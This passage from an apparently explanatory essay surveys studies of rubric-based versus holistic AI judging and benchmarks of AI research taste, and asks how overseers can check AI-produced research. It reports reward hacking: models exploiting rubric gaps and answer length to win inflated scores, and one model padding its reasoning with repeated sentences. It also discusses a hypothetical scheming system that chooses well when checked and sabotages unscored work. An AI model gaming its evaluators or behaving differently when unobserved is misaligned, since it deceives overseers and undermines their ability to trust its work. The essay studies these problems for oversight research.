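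Spangher and colleagues show that a model can learn something from examples that the study's criteria lack, and they rule out several mundane explanations. They do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself. No specialist wrote criteria specifically for the study, and a good editor or mathematician might have thought of some that the search methods missed.

The choices are also a poor guide to truth. A citation count measures attention, and a project may accept a code change because it suits the maintainers' priorities. The full model had also partly learned which companies journalists favour. When the researchers compared press releases only with others from the same company, the gap in predicting which ones journalists would cover fell from 0.107 to 0.065. An overseer who wants correct answers might prefer to leave out this favouritism.

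### What happens when the criteria do the choosing

The gap matters more if an AI developer uses the criteria to choose between answers. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of texts that had competed with each other, such as stories written for the same prompt. When the full model and the criteria picked different stories, readers had preferred the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For mathematics answers that the asker accepted, the ratio was 1.4. These advantages are moderate, and people still preferred the criteria's choice in many of the disagreements.

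The researchers also had three language models write 18 new responses to each prompt and added some written by people. Both the full model and the model with written criteria ranked the whole pool. On average, the full model's top choice came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top choice came at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. A response picked at random would average the 50th. Choosing by the criteria therefore lost more of what the full model rewards than the other way round.

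In one example, the prompt was about a necromancer. The story ranked first by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. It got full marks for building and resolving tension and none for the narrator's voice. The story ranked first by the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice and none for tension. Each story was around tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

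Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The more a developer emphasises written criteria, the more unwritten preference gets lost. Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. The full model has access to most of what the criteria measure, so the stories it ranks highest should do fairly well on them. No people rated the new stories, so both models' selections may be poor. Nobody trained an AI system on either ranking, and training is where a developer would expect the largest effect.

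### Rubrics and overall scores in AI training

Other researchers have trained AI systems on written criteria, and in some of these experiments rubrics did better than overall judgements. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer medical questions. In one version, a judge model gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. In another, the judge also had a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for that question, which a stronger model had written with the help of a reference answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, training with the rubrics improved the score by up to 31% relative to training with overall scores alone.

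In a smaller comparison, the model trained on plain overall scores got 23.9% on HealthBench. It got 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer but no rubric, 32.0% with rubrics that the stronger model had written without seeing a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics based on reference answers. Either a rubric or a reference answer alone therefore gave most of the improvement. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours a model trained with them, although there was a smaller gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

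In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the best results came from giving the judge the rubric and asking for a single overall score. This worked better than checking the criteria one by one and adding up the points with fixed weights. With clinicians, by contrast, a simple sum usually did better than their overall verdicts. One possible reason for the difference is that a single dangerous error can ruin a medical answer however many good points it makes, and a sum doesn't reflect that well.

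Overall scores have weaknesses too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes a model trained only on a judge's overall scores. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with another model's, rose from 30.0% to 42.2%. When corrected for answer length, the rate fell slightly, from 28.2% to 26.9%. The model had apparently learned to win by writing longer answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that an overall score also gives no information about which parts of an answer are strong or weak. With separate scores, a developer can at least look for the criterion that a model is exploiting.

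But rubrics do not prevent such exploitation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on rubrics for medical and scientific questions and checked the results with three stronger judge models. When a weaker model applied the rubric during training, it gave more and more credit that the answers hadn't earned. Early in the medical training, all three judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weaker model had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

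A better model applied the rubric much more accurately, but that didn't solve the problem. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the improvement came on criteria that check whether something is present, and a longer answer with more claims will satisfy more of those. It also has more room for mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover.

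Both verdicts in that experiment came from AI judges, so the verdicts given without the rubric may have been wrong. But the pattern is what we would expect if a rubric covers only part of what makes an answer good. During training, a model can learn to exploit what the rubric leaves out, just as it can learn to exploit what a judge fails to notice.

Spangher and colleagues also asked the model that scored the criteria to predict people's choices directly. For citations, its overall judgement scored 0.835, far better than the criteria, though it may have memorised which papers became famous. For stories, it scored 0.607 and the criteria did better. Neither method is always better, and in some cases the result depends on which part of the problem the judge divides.

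Zhang (2026) tested this in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* by having AI judges decide whether a reference answer supported another answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. If the reference lists four correct items and the answer gives two of them, a judge that splits the answer into claims will find both correct. It may then label the whole answer fully supported, because no claim covers the two missing items.

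Splitting answers into claims often failed to reveal omissions on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it split the answer into claims, about 47% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. Across four judge models, judging the answer as a whole beat splitting it by 7 to 16 percentage points.

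The result was different for common misconceptions, where the bad answers contradicted the reference instead of leaving things out. Checking claims one at a time is a good way to find a false one, and here it worked at least as well as judging the answer whole, and clearly better for two of the four models.

Zhang created the incomplete answers by cutting complete ones in half, which favours a judge that counts missing items. When Zhang labelled 60 of the examples by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer did slightly better than overall judgement. But Ought's judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing, and three correct answers about an X-ray can miss a collapsed lung that nobody asked about. Splitting the reference avoids this problem only when somebody already has a complete answer to split, and a researcher choosing the next experiment doesn't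 have one.

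## Research taste: judgement that can be tested only by its results

Researchers call the skill of choosing well between ideas, when there is no reference answer to check against, taste. For example, a researcher may have five ideas that all look reasonable but time for only one more experiment. In a few months she will know what that experiment shows, but she will probably never know what the other four would have shown.

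### What researchers mean by taste

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines taste as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions" when a question is open-ended and has no obvious way to find the right answer. It credits the idea to the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. Taste can be strategic (choosing which problem to work on) or tactical (choosing how to work on it).

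The mathematician Richard Hamming gave a well-known account of strategic taste in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. At Bell Labs he used to eat lunch with the chemists, and he asked them what the important problems in their field were and, later, why they weren't working on them. Hamming considered a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel didn't qualify because, although it would matter a great deal, nobody has a reasonable way to attack it. Researchers who choose problems by this standard have to judge work that nobody has done yet.

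Research taste is slow to learn because results can take months. Olah suggests that beginners write down research ideas and ask a mentor to score each one from 1 to 10. Beginners then get feedback in minutes, but they learn to predict the mentor's judgement, which may be wrong. A forum comment, *Research is exploration*, adds that taste comes from experience with experiments, including experience passed on in textbooks and interviews, and that it loses value as a field moves into new areas.

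The reasons for a choice rarely settle whether it is right. Suppose one researcher wants to train a model on cleaner data and another wants to use more data. The first says that the model will learn the errors in the data, and the second says that rare facts appear only in large collections. Both are correct, but they disagree about which effect is larger in this case, which is what the experiment would measure. Two AI systems debating the question would soon reach the same disagreement, and the judge would have no simple fact to check, such as a pixel or a prime number, that would settle it.

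### Measuring taste by the computing it saves

The most direct test of taste in AI systems is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which gave people and models the same eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how efficiently each chose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that no model can learn the solutions, but they describe a similar one. The researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) for training a small model from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, yet both count equally in the score, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Chinese and how many times to repeat the Zulu.

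To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn let the person or model under test describe experiments but not write code. A fixed AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results without suggesting what to do next. It was not told whether a person or a model had written the description. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI, within 120 hours overall.

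Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not allow them to use AI to help design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

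The measure of taste is the compute multiplier. If the best expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ended with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score, so an expert who passed that score after 10 hours would give the model a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Each model made six attempts at each problem, and its overall multiplier is an average over all its attempts.

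Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert and cost about a thirtieth as much ($282 per attempt instead of $9,123). The comparison is strict because it sets a model's average attempt against the best of about three people. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have improved more steadily, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months.

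Separating the choice of experiments from the coding is one way to decompose research, and it hides from the researcher anything a programmer might notice while writing the code. To test whether this did any harm, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were separate. They found no sign that separating the jobs did harm, though the measurement isn't precise enough to rule out a moderate loss. The choice of experiments was not itself split up, because one researcher saw all the earlier results.

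They also found that Opus 5.0 chose better when it wrote more between experiments. In one version, it had to write 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for a result, unless the experiment finished first. It often committed to a numerical prediction and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its usual highest setting, though the difference could be due to chance. The general trend suggests that explicit reasoning can supply some of what people call taste, whereas writing out reasons made models worse at recognising faces.

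TasteVal measures only part of taste, since it supplies the problem and returns a reliable score quickly. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the models, which is closer to ordinary research, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts Opus was compared with had seen their scores. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts measured early on how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

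None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The test therefore provides little evidence about flashes of insight in people or machines.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Other studies test predictions rather than a series of experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from published papers, removed the results, and asked a model and human experts which idea had done better. The model was GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and able to search earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, it got 64.4% right, while 25 experts, voting in groups of five, got 48.9%, which is about chance.

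A model might pick up traces of published results, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished research. It got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

The system learned only from which idea had won. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was only 48%. They suspect that the reasoning, which the model had produced itself, was too poor to learn from, so this result is weak evidence against using reasons in general. They did not score the reasons, but they did look for bad ones indirectly. For example, they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which mostly did not change the system's choices. They also checked 289 superficial features, such as how mathematical an idea looked. On pairs where the feature favoured the losing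 idea, accuracy fell below 62% for only 34 of the features. An overseer can use such tests on a judge who gives no reasons, but they can catch only the biases that somebody thinks of.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan did read their models' reasons in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). They trained a small model on similar pairs, and it also reached 77%. Versions that had to give reasons before answering scored about 71% to 73%. One of these stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another would prefer an idea because it was "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. Both were right more than 70% of the time. A third was about as accurate and wrote coherent explanations, but coherence doesn't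 show that an explanation is true or that the model used it, and none of these studies tested either.

People seem to have one advantage over models, which is that they can tell which of their predictions to trust. A researcher needs this ability to act on a rare good prediction. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered feasible to predict and 5% of the time on those they considered infeasible. The models showed no comparable ability to identify when they were likely to be right.

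*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments they had designed. Six models read recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. Separate AI systems then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. The models' estimates were more accurate than assuming the average success rate for every experiment. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the short descriptions, predicted about as well, so the background reading gave the designers no measurable advantage.

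The model's rankings were less useful. AI auditors judged its top-ranked experiment to be the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had written down first did about as well as using its ranking.

Two studies measure taste against people's opinions instead of results. Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had stated a preference. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among researchers was 77%. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, collected more than 90,000 AI proposals across four research areas. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. AI ideas that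 no human paper shared got the worst reviews. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that these ideas were weak, not that researchers had overlooked them. That is plausible, but reviewers might also give a low rating to an idea that is ahead of its time.

### The case for trusting a record

If reasons do so little to show whether a judgement is right, perhaps an overseer should stop asking for them and look only at how often a judge has been right. People already rely on results in serious matters. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they worked, because they could see that patients fell unconscious and woke up again.

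Judging research taste by its track record avoids several problems with judging it by arguments. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument in which nobody can find the mistake, but can't make an experiment succeed by arguing well. Someone with good judgement isn't penalised for explaining it badly. The overseer also doesn't risk replacing a good intuition with a worse one that is easier to defend, as a Go grandmaster would if he played only the moves he could best justify.

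Even modest accuracy is valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas and can afford to try one from each pair. A coin toss would pick the better idea about 50 times, and a judge who is right 64% of the time would pick it about 64 times. The laboratory would get the better idea about 14 more times for the same money, without understanding any of the choices. Demanding reasons would make sense only if they raised accuracy further or revealed a danger that the results did not.

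As of early 2026, leading AI companies did not seem to rely on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Kanke cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence of this at any of four companies.

### Two hundred decisions

The trouble is that a record must be long before it means much. Suppose an overseer wants to tell a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses. She accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for someone whose accuracy differs from chance, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real skill. The number of decisions she needs is roughly

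n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. An exact calculation gives a few more decisions, for a total of about 200. Over 200 decisions, a guesser will usually get between 86 and 114 right. The skilled judge will get 120 right on average, and more than 114 about four times in five. Over 20 decisions, the skilled judge would average 12 and the guesser 10, which is too close to tell them apart reliably.

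A researcher who finishes four projects a year would need 50 years to make 200 such decisions. A laboratory could run the projects in parallel, but the unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' study took about 103 hours each to carry out. At that rate, 200 projects would take 20,600 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Twenty people could finish in six months. If the trend in TasteVal continued, the best model by then would be about four times as efficient as the one they had tested, and they would have to repeat the test on the new model.

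More skilled judges can be identified from fewer decisions, about 20 for a judge who is right 80% of the time. Quick experiments also make it cheap to build a long track record. In Kanke's study, five experiments designed by a single AI agent cost about $15, so 200 would cost around $600. An overseer can therefore check an AI system's taste cheaply on small, fast questions, but checking it is harder on large projects, where a bad choice wastes the most.

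Ordinary research also records results only for the ideas a laboratory tries. The laboratory tries the ones its judge prefers, so it never finds out whether a rejected idea would have done better. Kanke could measure this only by attempting every experiment. Someone who wanted the same information about year-long projects would have to spend years on ideas their own adviser thought were bad.

A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Mule and colleagues' model, trained on language tasks, fell from 77% to 46% on newer ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. They counted an answer only if the model gave it with the ideas in either order, so random answers would score 25%. The model had kept some skill, but an overseer who relied on the first figure would have trusted it far too much. Kahneman and Klein's conditions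 imply the same risk, because a judge who moves to a new kind of problem, as research requires, has had no feedback on it.

The most serious worry is that an AI system might behave differently when nobody is scoring it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on automating AI safety research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. A track record is useful evidence about the process only if the system acts the same way when people can't check its work. A scheming system, one that secretly seeks power for its own ends, could choose well whenever it expected a check and sabotage the rest, and after 200 scored decisions its record would look the same as an honest system's.

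An overseer could hide which decisions she will score. This works for small experiments that she has the resources to run anyway, but not for a question that takes ten years to settle, because the system can infer that nobody will score its decision in time.

### Whether people recognise good work when they see it

Overseers would not need such long records if they could tell whether research was good by examining it. Wentworth, who criticised decomposition because a single badly split subproblem can ruin a project, traces most of his disagreements with Christiano to this point. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he gives his best guess at Christiano's view, which is that checking a solution is generally easy. If so, people can hand research to AI systems and keep what turns out to be good.

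Wentworth bases his view partly on the products in his house. He thinks that if he researched almost any of them, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects AI systems to produce safety research whose flaws go unnoticed in the same way.

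The two had already argued at length about portable air conditioners. A model with a single hose cools itself with air from the room and blows that air outside, so the same amount of hot air leaks into the house from outdoors. Suppose the machine removes 3 kilowatts of heat and blows out 300 cubic metres of air an hour, and it is 10°C hotter outside. Cooling a cubic metre of air by one degree means removing about 1.2 kilojoules, so the leak adds 300 × 10 × 1.2 = 3,600 kilojoules an hour, or 1 kilowatt, which wastes a third of the cooling. The buyer is still satisfied, because the air in front of the machine feels cold.

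The example supports both sides. The buyer is unlikely to think of the leak, but once somebody mentions it, she can understand it in a minute and test it with a thermometer. Debate is designed for this situation, since a rival has an incentive to point out the flaw. But Wentworth and Christiano both knew about the leak and still disagreed about how bad these machines are and how far to trust the official energy ratings. A commenter objected that a buyer only needs a machine that improves her life, not the best possible one. That standard is fair for air conditioners but risky for research meant to keep an AI system under control, where one unnoticed flaw could matter more than all the merits.

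Even results do not always show whether a judgement was good. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 people each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the person who made one of the connectors can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. A failed research programme can likewise leave researchers unsure whether any particular decision was right.

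Carlsmith takes a position between the two, because he thinks the answer depends on the kind of research. Checking is easiest when the aim is to raise a single number, as in TasteVal. Most empirical science has no such number, but researchers can make predictions and run more experiments, and he thinks people have a good record of judging it. Much AI safety research is empirical in this way. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work where neither experiments nor formal methods such as proof can help, so people can only think about a claim and argue. He gives philosophy and futurism as examples and notes that disagreements in them last a long time. He also counts the original proposals for iterated amplification and debate as conceptual research.

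He doubts that decomposition would be enough to judge the hardest work. A huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even with the task divided among them and AI systems debating it in front of them. But he points out that, for now, overseers need to judge only work at the level of the best human researchers, not work far beyond human ability. His plan is to automate empirical safety research first, where checking is easier, and use it to find out which methods of oversight work and how AI systems behave where nobody can check them. He is cautiously optimistic that this first step does not require major conceptual advances. If it does, people will have to judge those advances mostly by argument.

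Recent results fit his division. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The best model now chooses experiments more efficiently than experts when a score comes back quickly, while another leading model agreed with safety researchers about which proposal was better only 60% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how the open-ended tasks are scored, because even a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.
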